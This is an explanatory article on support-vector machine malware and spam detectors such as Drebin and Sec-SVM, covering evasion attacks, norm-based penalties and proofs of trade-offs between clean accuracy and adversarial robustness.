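# Trade-offs between detection accuracy and adversarial robustness in secure support-vector machines

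## Linear SVM detectors and how malware evades them

A support-vector machine (SVM) is a machine-learning method that sorts items into two classes. Training uses labelled examples to find the boundary that separates the classes with the widest possible margin, while allowing but penalizing some errors on those examples. SVMs are among the most common classifiers in malware detection, spam filtering and network intrusion detection. In all these fields, attackers have a reason to alter malicious items until the detector classifies them as harmless. A developer can train an SVM so that attackers have to alter more, but the detector then often misses more of the malware that nobody has altered.

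*DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) reports results for two linear SVMs from the 2025 Robust Android Malware Detection Competition. Drebin, an Android malware detector from 2014, uses an ordinary SVM, while Sec-SVM is a variant that caps the weight of every feature. Of 1,250 unmodified malicious apps, Drebin caught 966 (77.3%) and Sec-SVM 942 (75.4%). After a simulated attacker changed up to 25 features of each malicious app, Drebin caught 6 and Sec-SVM 187. False alarms hardly differed, at 18 for Drebin and 22 for Sec-SVM out of 5,000 harmless apps. Sec-SVM therefore caught 24 fewer unmodified malicious apps than Drebin and 181 more modified ones, though it still missed 85% of the modified apps.

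Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, proposed Sec-SVM and found an exchange in the same direction on older apps. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector brought the ordinary SVM down to a detection rate of 60% by changing two features per app, and needed fifteen to do the same to Sec-SVM. On unaltered malware Sec-SVM was only slightly worse. (The paper calls this an improvement of about ten times; fifteen over two is seven and a half.)

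### The score and the training objective

A linear detector describes each app by a vector x of feature values and computes a score

f(x) = w·x + b

where w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant, the bias. In the simplest setting the detector flags an app when f(x) is zero or more. Training picks w and b from a set of labelled apps, with the label yᵢ equal to +1 for malware and −1 for a benign app, by minimising

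½ w·w + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

The expression inside the sum is the hinge loss. It is zero for a malicious app that scores 1 or higher. A malicious app that scores 0.4 is on the correct side of the boundary but too close to it, so its loss is 0.6. One that scores −1 is on the wrong side and has a loss of 2.

The term ½ w·w controls the margin. Apps that score exactly +1 or −1 lie at a Euclidean distance of 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so smaller weights mean a wider margin. The objective does not account for an attacker who measures distance by the number of edited features instead. The constant C sets how heavily the objective penalizes errors. As *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes, a larger C gives fewer margin violations but a narrower margin. On Android data, Demontis and colleagues saw little effect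 of C on accuracy except at high values, where the SVM overfitted, and they set C to 1 throughout.

As Biggio and colleagues explain, the SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of the training apps, w = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ. Each αᵢ is between 0 and C, and it is zero for every app that lies safely beyond the margin. When the features are zeros and ones, the weight of a feature is therefore the total α of the malicious apps that have it, minus the total α of the benign apps that have it. A feature that appears in many hard-to-classify benign apps and in hardly any malicious ones gets a large negative weight.

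### Drebin's features and weights

Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) designed *Drebin* to be light enough for a phone, so it analyzes an app's files without running the app. It uses eight sets of features. Four come from the manifest, the file in which every Android app declares its structure and needs: hardware components, requested permissions, app components (such as screens and background services) and filtered intents (the messages the app listens for). The other four come from the compiled code: calls to system functions that require a permission, the permissions the code actually uses, calls the researchers judged suspicious, and network addresses. Each distinct string is one feature, with the value 1 if the app contains it and 0 if not. The original data, 123,453 benign apps and 5,560 malicious ones, yielded about 545,000 features.

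Apart from the bias, an app's score is the sum of the weights of the features it contains, because absent features are encoded as zero. An analyst can therefore see how much each feature contributed. For FakeInstaller, a malware family that sends text messages to premium numbers, the features with the largest weights were the call sendSMS (1.12), the permission to send SMS (0.84) and telephony hardware (0.57). The features also help explain the detector's mistakes. Most false alarms were benign apps that use SMS and read sensitive data, often with little ordinary behaviour to offset those features. Drebin also missed many apps of the Gappusin family, which mainly download other malware and contain too few malicious features to be detected.

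Features with negative weights are evidence that an app is harmless, and they matter for evasion. *Android Malware Detection*, a tutorial for the Python library SecML, breaks down the score of one malicious app from a subset of the Drebin data. The permission to send SMS accounts for 12.6% of the total absolute contribution and pushes the score toward malware, while use of the phone's vibration accounts for 4.4% and pushes it the other way. Ten features make up 67% of the total, out of more than 1.2 million features in the data set.

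A weight reflects only a correlation in the training data. Tegegn and Rubin (2026), in *The Illusion of Success*, tested six detectors on Android apps from 2011 to 2023. Drebin did best overall, but a deliberately naive SVM that used only the names of an app's code packages came within about 5% of it on the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. Drebin is still the most common baseline, used in 22% of the 158 detection papers that Tegegn and Rubin reviewed.

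### Detection rate, false positive rate and the ROC curve

Two rates describe a detector's performance on unaltered apps:

detection rate = TP / (TP + FN)

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

TP is the number of malicious apps the detector flags, and FN is the number it misses. FP is the number of benign apps it flags, and TN is the number it passes. The detection rate is also called the true positive rate or recall.

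Both rates depend on the threshold the score must reach. A lower threshold catches more malware but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, and two detectors are comparable only at the same false positive rate. Arp and colleagues reported that Drebin detects 94% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. The average American smartphone had 32 to 41 apps at the time, so a 1% rate means about one false alarm for every two or three phones, which the researchers considered acceptable.

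Drebin's detection rates of 94% in 2014 and 77% in the 2025 competition were measured under different test conditions. Arp and colleagues randomly split one pool of apps into training and test sets. The competition used apps from 2017 to 2019 for training and apps from 2020 to 2022 for testing, and Drebin's false positive rate in the competition was 0.36%. Newer test apps and a stricter threshold both tend to lower the detection rate.

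### Evasion and the attack budget

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a malicious sample after training, without altering the training data, so that the detector classifies it as benign. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, formulate this as the optimisation problem of finding the vector x′ that minimises the detector's score f(x′) while staying within a maximum distance d_max of the original x. This maximum is the attack budget. For spam, it might be the number of words a spammer can change before the message stops making sense. For Drebin's binary features, it is the number of features the attacker can change. The attacker lowers the score as far as the budget allows because a small shift in the threshold can easily catch a sample that barely crosses the boundary.

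The gradient of a linear score is the weight vector w, which is the same for every app. An attacker who can make k changes lowers the score most by choosing, among the features where a change lowers the score, the k with the largest weights in absolute value. How much the score drops depends on how the weights are spread across the features. The example here uses two invented detectors with four features each, and a malicious app that has the first three features.

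| | Malicious app | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends text messages | 1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Reads the phone's identifier | 1 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Starts when the phone boots | 1 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Plays media | 0 | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| Bias | | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Score as it stands | | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Score with the fourth feature added | | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Both detectors give the original app the same score and flag it. Adding one feature is enough to evade detector A, but to evade detector B the attacker would also have to remove one of the malicious features. The weight of −2.5 is realistic, since Demontis and colleagues measured a largest absolute weight of about 2.5 in their ordinary SVM, compared with 0.5 in Sec-SVM.

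However, detector B raises a false alarm on a legitimate messaging app with all four features, scoring it 0.5, while A scores it −1.0. That app and the altered malware have identical vectors, so no detector built on these four features can tell them apart.

Real weights give similar results. In SecML's tutorial, which tested only ten malicious apps, half got past an ordinary SVM after fewer than ten changes, all of them additions.

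### What the attacker knows

Demontis and colleagues rank attackers by how much they know about the detector. The weakest attacker knows nothing about it. To simulate this case, the researchers used malware that a commercial tool had obfuscated without regard to Drebin, and the detection rate at 1% false positives never fell below 90%. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the features and the type of classifier, trains a substitute model on other apps, and picks changes that work against the substitute. The strongest attacker knows the actual w and b. Few real attackers will learn that much, but this case shows the worst an attacker can do with a given number of changes, and the figures of two and fifteen changes come from it.

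The competition's attacker knew Drebin's features and could query the detector for scores without limit, but had no direct access to the model. Against a linear detector, this access is close to full knowledge, because changing one feature changes the score by exactly that feature's weight.

### Additions, removals and working files

The four-feature attack needed only an addition, and attacks in this literature mostly add features because the malware has to keep working. Declaring an extra permission doesn't change what an app already does, but removing a permission or a system call may disable a function the malware depends on. Android can also close an app whose code no longer passes its integrity checks. Demontis and colleagues therefore simulated one attacker who could only add features and another who could also remove them from the code, though never from the manifest. Even when removal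 was allowed, the full-knowledge attack added all five of the features it changed most often on the ordinary SVM, and each was present in fewer than 4% of malicious apps.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, trace the weakness to the way a linear score adds benign and malicious evidence into one total. Enough benign evidence cancels out the malicious evidence, even though every malicious feature is still present. Lowd and Meek demonstrated the same thing on spam filters more than twenty years ago by padding messages with words typical of legitimate mail.

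The attacks described so far take place in feature space, where the attacker edits a list of zeros and ones without building an app. A problem-space attack alters the real file, which must still install and work. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, explain why success in feature space does not simply carry over to problem space. Feature extraction turns an app z into a vector x = φ(z), but φ has no inverse, so a given x′ may match no app or many. A real attack also has to meet constraints that do not apply to editing a vector: the attacker must be able to make the change automatically, the malicious behaviour must survive it, the result should look plausible to a human analyst, and it has to withstand preprocessing such as the removal of unused code. Changes to a file also introduce side-effect features, each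 of which adds its own weight to a linear score and may push it towards malware.

Herzog and colleagues treat a feature-space attack as a theoretical upper bound on what an attacker can do, but the bound holds only for the stated limit on the number of changed features. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that such a limit is less relevant to an attacker who works on files, and their problem-space attack produced working apps that evaded both Drebin and Sec-SVM.

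## Matching the SVM's penalty to the expected attack

In the four-feature example, detector B was harder to evade than detector A because none of its weights was large. Small, even weights defend well against an attacker who edits a few features, but poorly against some other attacks. The penalty on the weights during training, which is ½ w·w in the ordinary SVM, determines what kind of weights the detector ends up with, so a developer can choose a penalty to fit the expected attack.

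### How far an attack can lower the score

A norm measures the size of a vector. The 1-norm adds up the absolute values of the entries, so for yes-or-no features the 1-norm of a change is the number of edited features. The 2-norm, or Euclidean norm, is straight-line length. The infinity-norm is the largest absolute value among the entries.

Suppose an attacker adds a change δ to a malicious sample x, and the size of δ is at most ε in some norm ‖·‖. The bias cancels, and the drop in the score is

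f(x) − f(x + δ) = −w·δ ≤ ε‖w‖*

where ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights: the largest value of w·z over all vectors z with ‖z‖ ≤ 1. The bound follows from that definition, since −δ/ε is one such vector. If the features can take any value, some change of size ε achieves the full drop. Russu, in a doctoral thesis on secure classifiers, gives the general rule for finding duals: the dual of the p-norm is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The 2-norm is therefore its own dual, and the 1-norm and the infinity-norm are duals of each other.

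An attacker must change a flagged sample by at least f(x)/‖w‖* to bring it down to the boundary. This is the sample's distance from the boundary, and it depends on the norm used to measure the change. Consider two invented detectors with ten features each. One puts a weight of 1 on a single feature and 0 on the others, while the other puts 0.5 on all ten. A malicious sample scores 1 on both.

| Norm that limits the attacker | Dual norm | Distance, one weight of 1 | Distance, ten weights of 0.5 |
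|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm (total change) | Infinity-norm | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2-norm (Euclidean) | 2-norm | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| Infinity-norm (change per feature) | 1-norm | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The width of an SVM's margin depends on the norm used to measure it. Spreading the weight across features doubles the distance to the decision boundary for an attacker with a limit on total change, but cuts it to a fifth for an attacker who can change every feature slightly.

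Dividing w and b by ten changes no decision and no distance, so shrinking the weights does not by itself improve robustness. SVM training fixes the scale by requiring every training sample to score at least 1 on its own side. If a boundary can satisfy this for all samples, each sample lies at least 1/‖w‖* from it. The linear classifier that withstands the largest attack on the training data is then the one whose weights have the smallest dual norm, a result that *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) takes from earlier work on robust optimisation.

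For yes-or-no features, the dual-norm bound is loose because an attacker can't make all K edits to the feature with the largest weight. In their Android paper, Demontis and colleagues show that K edits lower the score by at most the sum of the K largest absolute weights, which is at most K times the infinity-norm. On detector A, whose two largest weights are 2.5 and 1.0, two edits can lower the score by at most 3.5, while the dual-norm bound is 5. The two bounds are equal only when the K largest absolute weights are equal.

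### Worst-case training and the norm penalty

Most training sets contain some samples that end up on the wrong side of any straight boundary. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that a norm penalty is still a form of protection in that case. They imagine an adversary who shifts the training samples by δ₁, …, δₘ, with a single budget c for all of them together. If no linear boundary separates the two classes, then for every w and b

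max Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ + δᵢ)) = c‖w‖* + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

where the maximum on the left runs over all shifts with Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c. Minimising the worst-case hinge loss is thus the same as minimising the ordinary hinge loss plus a penalty on the dual norm.

The proof starts from the fact that shifting sample i changes its score by at most ‖δᵢ‖ times ‖w‖*. Its hinge loss rises by no more than that, so the total rise is at most c‖w‖*. The adversary can reach this bound by using the whole budget on one sample. Since the data are not separable, every choice of w and b leaves some sample on the wrong side, and any further fall in that sample's score raises the loss by the same amount. If all samples scored well beyond 1 on the correct side, a small shift would add no loss, and the penalty would overstate the damage.

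The non-separability condition may not hold for a detector like Drebin, whose original data had about four times as many features as apps. With so many features, a linear boundary can often fit the training set perfectly. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) derives the same penalty without this condition. Its adversary moves probability instead of whole samples, and the amount of probability moved times the distance can total at most ρ. If labels are fixed and features can take any real value, the worst average hinge loss is the ordinary average plus ρ‖w‖*. This also holds for separable data, because the adversary can move a small part of one sample's probability far enough to land on the wrong side of the boundary. However, real features have limits, and once the model includes them, the equivalent problem is generally no longer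 a plain norm penalty.

The ordinary SVM penalises ½ w·w, half the squared 2-norm, whereas the theorem's penalty is c times the norm itself. Xu and colleagues point out that the two problems have the same solutions once the trade-off constant is adjusted. The ordinary SVM is therefore already a robust classifier against Euclidean shifts.

These results are more useful for choosing the shape of the penalty than its strength. The constant c limits the total change across the entire training set, and in the worst case all of that change goes to a single sample that the detector already misclassifies. A real evader alters every malicious file, each up to its own limit. Covering that case with the same kind of penalty would require a constant as large as mc for m samples, which Xu and colleagues consider far too conservative. Setting a separate limit for each sample leads to a different training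 problem.

The theorem also allows the adversary to shift both benign and malicious samples, although an adversary only has reason to shift the malicious ones. Russu explains that a developer can correct for this by setting a different C for each class, at the risk of more false alarms. *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* (Russu, Demontis and colleagues, 2016) lists unequal error penalties among the changes that can drastically improve a linear classifier's security, but *Securing Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (Demontis, 2018) describes the gain as slight.

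### Three attacks and their penalties

| Attack | Limit on the attacker | Matching penalty | Typical weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small total movement, as in blurring an image | 2-norm | ½‖w‖₂² (standard SVM) | Uneven, few exact zeros |
| Edits to a few features, as in adding words to spam | 1-norm | ‖w‖∞ (infinity-norm SVM) | Nearly equal in absolute value |
| A small change to every feature | Infinity-norm | ‖w‖₁ (1-norm SVM) | Mostly zero |

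All three SVMs keep the hinge loss and differ only in the penalty. The infinity-norm SVM, for example, minimises ‖w‖∞ + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)).

The infinity-norm penalty depends only on the largest absolute weight. Raising the other weights to that size doesn't increase the penalty, so the weight of every feature that helps even slightly tends to rise to the common maximum. The 1-norm penalty grows by the same amount for each unit of weight, whichever feature receives it. A feature gets a non-zero weight only if that weight reduces the hinge loss by more than it adds to the penalty, and many features end up with a weight of exactly zero. Zero weights help against an attacker who shifts every feature by ε, since each feature with a non-zero weight contributes ε|wⱼ| to the fall in the score.

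Malware and spam mostly belong in the middle row of the table, so the infinity-norm SVM is the natural candidate. It is also convenient to train, because its objective can be written as a linear program. Sec-SVM also controls the size of the largest weight, but with caps on the weights instead of a penalty.

It is less clear how to match the penalty to the attack for SVMs with nonlinear kernels, which draw a linear boundary in a transformed space. Xu and colleagues extend their equivalence to these SVMs, but their budget then limits movement in the transformed space. Russu objects that attackers edit the original features, and that editing one feature can change a sample's similarity to almost all the training samples. Russu and colleagues therefore treat the choice of kernel as the crucial decision for nonlinear SVMs.

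### Tests on spam, PDF malware and digits

Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, compared five penalties under attack. Besides the three in the table, they used two mixtures. The elastic-net SVM combines the 1-norm with the squared 2-norm:

(1 − λ)‖w‖₁ + (λ/2)‖w‖₂²

The octagonal SVM, which they introduced, combines the 1-norm with the infinity-norm:

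(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞

Both λ and ρ lie between 0 and 1 (this ρ is unrelated to the transport cost above). Raising ρ makes the weights more even, and lowering it sets more of them to zero. The penalty is named for its unit ball, which is an octagon when there are two features.

The spam data came from a 2007 collection of about 75,000 emails, with 200 yes-or-no features that record whether particular words are present. The attacker could add or remove any word. The PDF data contained about 5,500 legitimate and 6,000 malicious files, with 114 features that count keywords for actions such as opening an embedded document. Removing a keyword may break the file, so the attacker could only add keywords, and no count could exceed the largest value in the training data.

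From each data set, the researchers drew 500 benign and 500 malicious samples at random, used half for training and half for testing, and repeated the experiment five times. The attacker knew everything about the detector. The researchers measured performance as the area under the ROC curve (AUC) up to a false positive rate of 10%, which summarises detection at thresholds that produce relatively few false alarms.

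On both data sets, the infinity-norm SVM held up best as the number of changes grew, as the dual-norm argument predicts for attacks that change few features. The octagonal SVM also resisted reasonably well. Each run used only 500 training samples, which is small for malware detection, so the ranking of the SVMs is more reliable than the specific performance figures.

Demontis uses the handwritten digits to attack the same detectors in two ways. The SVMs had to distinguish 9s, which stood in for malware, from 8s. One attack had a 1-norm budget of 2,000 gray levels, enough to switch almost eight pixels fully from black to white. The other had a Euclidean budget of 250, or about nine gray levels per pixel if spread evenly over all 784. Demontis reports the scores of one image of a 9 after each attack, and a negative score means the attack succeeded.

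| SVM | Score after the 1-norm attack | Score after the Euclidean attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.19 | 0.24 |
| Infinity-norm | 1.1 | −0.84 |
| 1-norm | −4.2 | −0.083 |
| Elastic-net | −0.68 | 1.8 |
| Octagonal | 0.032 | −0.11 |

The infinity-norm SVM withstood the attack on few pixels but failed against the Euclidean one, while the standard SVM did the reverse. The 1-norm SVM, which relies on few pixels, failed badly when the attacker could rewrite a few of them. The elastic-net result fits the theory less neatly, because that SVM kept a much higher score under the Euclidean attack than the standard SVM, whose penalty is the one matched to that attack. This gap is weak evidence about which of the two is safer in general, since the test used a single image and the detectors may have scored it differently before the attack.

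None of these tests limited the attacker to a small change in every feature, so none tested the 1-norm SVM against the attack it suits. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) analyse that case mathematically in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*. They study linear classifiers on Gaussian data, in the limit where the numbers of samples and features grow together in a fixed ratio. Their training already includes a worst-case shift of every sample, and they add the norm penalty to that.

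In that setting, the 1-norm penalty beats the 2-norm penalty when attacks are large and training data are scarce. With as many samples as features, the best penalty moves gradually from the 2-norm to the 1-norm as the attack grows, and a norm between the two works best for medium-sized attacks. Matching the penalty to the attack is therefore not always best, particularly when the expected attack is small. But the theorems of Vilucchio and colleagues do not cover attacks with a 1-norm limit, so they don't show when the infinity-norm penalty is worth using on malware.

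### Evenness, sparsity and the cost of dense weights

To describe the weights that each penalty produces, Demontis and colleagues use two measures. With d features,

E = ‖w‖₁ / (d‖w‖∞)

S = (number of weights equal to zero) / d

E is the evenness of the weights, the average absolute weight divided by the largest. It is 1 when all weights have the same absolute value and 1/d when only one weight is nonzero. S is the sparsity of the weights. Demontis's thesis gives both as percentages.

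| SVM | PDF: S | PDF: E | Spam: S | Spam: E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 47 | 0 | 37 |
| Infinity-norm | 0 | 100 | 4 | 96 |
| 1-norm | 91 | 2 | 86 | 4 |
| Elastic-net | 55 | 13 | 67 | 6 |
| Octagonal | 69 | 29 | 12 | 88 |

Zero weights add nothing to the average, so E cannot exceed 1 − S. The octagonal SVM comes close to this limit on both data sets. On the PDF data, it uses about 35 of the 114 keywords and gives them nearly equal weights, whereas the 1-norm SVM uses about ten keywords with very unequal weights.

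The researchers chose C, λ and ρ by cross-validation on the training data, looking for the settings with the highest value of

AUC + αE + βS

The AUC is measured on unaltered samples and E is a proxy for security, so the selection needs no simulated attack. They set α and β to 0.1 for PDF files and digits, but raised α to 0.2 for spam to favour security. With both at 0.1, the ceiling on E limits the bonus αE + βS to 0.1, and any detector whose non-zero weights are all equal reaches that limit, even if it uses only one feature. Only the AUC then separates a detector that is hard to evade from one that a single edit might defeat. With α at twice β, dense and even weights get a larger bonus than sparse ones, which helps to explain why the octagonal SVM set 69% of its weights to zero on the PDF data but only 12% on spam.

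E also gave a misleading ranking on the PDF data. The octagonal SVM had a lower E than the standard SVM, 29% against 47%, yet it was harder to evade. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the attack, which could only add keywords, while E covers both adding and removing them. Adding a keyword lowers the score only if the keyword's weight is negative. Large positive weights and zero weights lower E, but this attacker can't exploit them. A measure for this attack would have to be based only on the negative weights.

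The researchers consider the problem negligible because E still let them tune the balance between security and sparsity. That is reasonable for choosing settings within one type of SVM, but E is a poor basis for ranking different detectors. Android malware raises the same difficulty because most attacks there only add features.

Even weights can lower clean accuracy, and they also require the detector to store and use a weight for every feature. In the Android paper, Demontis and colleagues describe an implicit trade-off between security and sparsity, since a secure model relies on many, possibly redundant, features. Russu goes further and calls the infinity-norm SVM unusable on mobile and embedded systems with tight limits on memory and computation. The octagonal SVM is meant for such devices.

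For a detector like Drebin, that verdict seems too strong. Storing a four-byte weight for each of its original features takes about 2.2 megabytes, and only the features present in an app add to the time needed to score it. The standard SVM had no zero weights in the spam and PDF tests either, so switching from it to the infinity-norm SVM would have barely changed the storage needed. The infinity-norm SVM is more demanding than the 1-norm SVM, which needed about a tenth of the PDF keywords, and its demands matter on devices much smaller than a phone.

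Dense, even weights also make decisions harder to explain. In SecML's example, an analyst could account for most of one app's score by checking ten features. If all weights had the same absolute value, each feature in an app with fifty features would contribute 2% of the total.

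## Why hardening loses clean detections, and when it does not

A detector trained only for performance on unaltered files gives the largest weights to the features that best separate malware from benign files. An attacker who can make only a few edits exploits those large weights. Hardening the detector, or training it to resist evasion, moves weight from those features to weaker and noisier ones. The hardened detector is then worse at using the evidence in unaltered malware. The number of detections lost depends on how much the weaker features can compensate, and sometimes none are lost.

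### A worked example with 101 features

In an invented example, samples have 101 independent, normally distributed features, each with a variance of 1 within each class. The first feature is strong, with a mean of +2 for malware and −2 for benign samples. The other 100 are weak, with means of +0.2 and −0.2. The strong feature alone separates the class means by 4 standard deviations. Each weak feature separates them by only 0.4, but the sum of all 100 also separates them by 4, because summing multiplies the gap by 100 and the standard deviation by only 10.

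Write μ for the vector of malware means, so that −μ holds the benign means. The mean scores of the two classes then differ by 2w·μ, and the score has a standard deviation of ‖w‖₂ in each class. A false positive rate of 1% puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the benign mean. An attacker who can shift a malicious sample by a total of T lowers its score by up to T‖w‖∞, which is the dual-norm bound. The detection rate is therefore

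Φ( (2w·μ − T‖w‖∞) / ‖w‖₂ − 2.33 )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Setting T to zero gives clean detection.

| | Uneven detector | Capped detector | Equal-weight detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the strong feature | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of each weak feature | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Gap between class means, in standard deviations | 5.66 | 5.37 | 4.38 |
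| Clean detection | 99.96% | 99.88% | 98.0% |
| Detection after a total shift of 3 | 88.7% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Detection after a total shift of 6 | 18% | 64% | 93% |

The uneven detector's weights are proportional to the means, which is the best choice for clean data when the features are independent and have equal variance. Halving the strong feature's weight raises the number of misses from about 4 to 12 in 10,000 clean malicious samples. This loss is small because the gap between the classes changes little near its maximum. The gap shrinks by only 5%, while the damage from each unit of attack, measured in standard deviations, shrinks by 37%.

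After rescaling, the equal-weight detector has a weight of 0.2 on every feature. The strong feature's weight, already reduced to 1 in the capped detector, falls to 0.2. Misses on clean malware rise to about 200 in 10,000, lowering clean detection by 1.9 percentage points. Detection under attack improves by only half a point against a total shift of 3, but by 29 points against a shift of 6. Below a shift of about 2.8, the capped detector does better than the equal-weight one even under attack, and below about 1.1 the uneven detector is the best of the three.

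The first reduction lowers clean detection only slightly here, partly because the 100 weak features together are as informative as the strong one. With only ten weak features, clean detection would be 96.9% for the uneven weights, 95.8% for the capped weights and 53% for equal weights.

### The best weights for each kind of attack

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, work out the best robust classifiers for this kind of data, with two normal classes of equal variance. Their attacker can alter samples of both classes, each by at most ε in a chosen norm. If the classes are equally common, the best linear detector has the weights that maximise

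(w·μ − ε‖w‖*) / ‖w‖₂

This matches the formula in the example when ε is half of T, so it also finds the best weights when the attacker alters only malware and the developer fixes the false positive rate.

If a Euclidean budget limits the attacker, the dual norm is ‖w‖₂ itself and the attack subtracts the same amount whatever the weights are, so the best weights for clean data are also the best under attack.

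Dobriban and colleagues prove a different rule for linear classifiers when each feature can change by at most ε. The rule moves every mean toward zero by ε and gives no weight to any feature whose mean is smaller than ε. In the example, an ε of 0.2 eliminates all 100 weak features, and clean detection drops to 95.3%.

When the attacker's total change is limited to ε, the same formula caps the weights. The best weights come from lowering the largest means to a common ceiling, so that the reductions add up to ε, and leaving the smaller means unchanged. Against a total shift of 3, the weights are 0.5 on the strong feature and 0.2 on the rest. This detector catches 99.4% of clean malware and 96.4% under attack, both higher than the equal-weight detector's rates. Against a shift of 6, the ceiling falls below 0.2, so equal weights are best. Capping weights is therefore a sensible defence against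 an attacker with a limited total change, but a cap lower than the attacker's budget requires loses clean detections without improving detection under attack.

When the classes differ in size, clean accuracy and robustness conflict again, even under Euclidean attacks. In an example from Dobriban and colleagues, one class makes up 20% of the samples, the mean vector has length 1 and ε is 0.5. The best threshold on the score x·μ is 0.69 for clean data and 1.39 under attack. By their formulas, raising the threshold from 0.69 to 1.39 increases the clean error from 11.2% to 13.7% and reduces the attacked error from 20.8% to 18.6%. They prove that no classifier can minimise both errors, however much training data it has.

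This result matters less for malware detection than it may seem to, because only the threshold changes and the weights keep the same proportions. A developer who has fixed the false positive rate has already set the threshold from benign samples, which no attacker manipulates.

### Proofs that a conflict is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known proof that robustness can reduce accuracy. Its data have one strong feature that equals the class label, +1 or −1, with probability p, and d weak features with means of +η or −η, depending on the class. Averaging the weak features gives more than 99% accuracy once η is at least 3/√d. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 2η can give the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the other class, so a classifier that relies on them is misled.

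Under the theorem, any classifier that errs on at most a share δ of clean samples is right on at most a share pδ/(1 − p) of attacked ones, where p is the probability that the strong feature is right. If p is 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

Tsipras and colleagues also prove a version for soft-margin SVMs. When η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, ordinary training gives an SVM with more than 99% accuracy on clean data and less than 1% under attack. Training against the worst-case shift gives an SVM that uses only the strong feature and has accuracy p both on clean data and under attack.

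Hardening here discards the many weak features and keeps the strong one, the reverse of the 101-feature example, because the attack is different. With 10,000 weak features and η at 0.04, the attacker shifts each feature by only 0.08, but the shifts add up to 800. An attacker limited to a total shift of 2 could reverse the strong feature, but would move the average of the weak features by only 0.0002. That would barely affect the classifier with more than 99% clean accuracy. So on the same data, accuracy and robustness conflict severely when the attack is spread over all features, but not when it is limited to a few. The theorem gives little reason to expect a conflict when malware authors can make only a few edits.

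Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, prove a conflict between accuracy and robustness for a much wider range of data. They assume that features are continuous and lie between 0 and 1, that the attack is Euclidean with radius r, and that the probability of belonging to one class varies smoothly with the features. They measure excess error, the error above that of the best possible classifier on clean data. Up to a factor of two, the excess error under attack equals the clean excess error plus the probability that a sample lies close enough to the decision boundary for the attack to push it across.

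The conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from small pockets in which one class is only slightly more common than the other. A classifier can draw a boundary around such a pocket, which exposes every sample near the boundary to attack, or it can ignore the pocket and misclassify most of the samples inside. If the pockets are small compared with r, ignoring them improves accuracy under attack but lowers it on clean data.

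The main theorem is a minimax result about the best error that any training method can guarantee over a family of distributions. When the class probability can vary quite abruptly, no method can achieve the best rate of improvement on both clean and attacked data across a certain range of attack sizes. The range starts at a lower limit that shrinks as the number of samples n grows, and it ends at a radius well below 1. For smaller attacks, the error from limited training data dominates, and one method can achieve both rates.

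In the paper's one-feature illustration, the lower limit on the radius is of order n^(−2/3), where n is the number of samples. At a radius of n^(−1/2), the attacked excess error can shrink like n^(−3/8), but only like n^(−1/3) for methods that keep the best clean rate. Ignoring constants, the error of those methods is larger by a factor of n^(1/24), or about 1.8 for a million samples. The range of radii narrows with more features, and for 100 features of the same smoothness, the lower limit for a million samples is about 0.76.

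The theorem does not cover Drebin's yes-or-no vectors, because they have no continuous density and even one edit has a Euclidean length of 1. The mechanism could still operate on such data, since a detector that makes an exception for an unusual group of apps gives attackers one more boundary to cross. In a simulation with 400 samples, Zhang and colleagues found that selecting a classifier by its error under attack instead of its clean error raised the clean excess error only modestly and left far fewer samples exposed. This agrees with the 101-feature example, where the first reduction sacrificed little clean accuracy.

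### Well-separated classes

Tsipras and colleagues use normal distributions, which always overlap to some extent. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the classes in real data often don't overlap. They call two classes r-separated if every sample of one is at least 2r away from every sample of the other. A classifier can then assign each input to the nearer class. Changing a sample by less than r cannot bring it nearer to the wrong class, so this classifier makes no errors on clean data or under any attack smaller than r.

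Yang and colleagues measured the distances between images of different classes in four image collections. Apart from a few mislabelled or very noisy images, the smallest distance was at least three times the usual attack size. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness seen in image classifiers comes from the training methods and is not inherent in the data.

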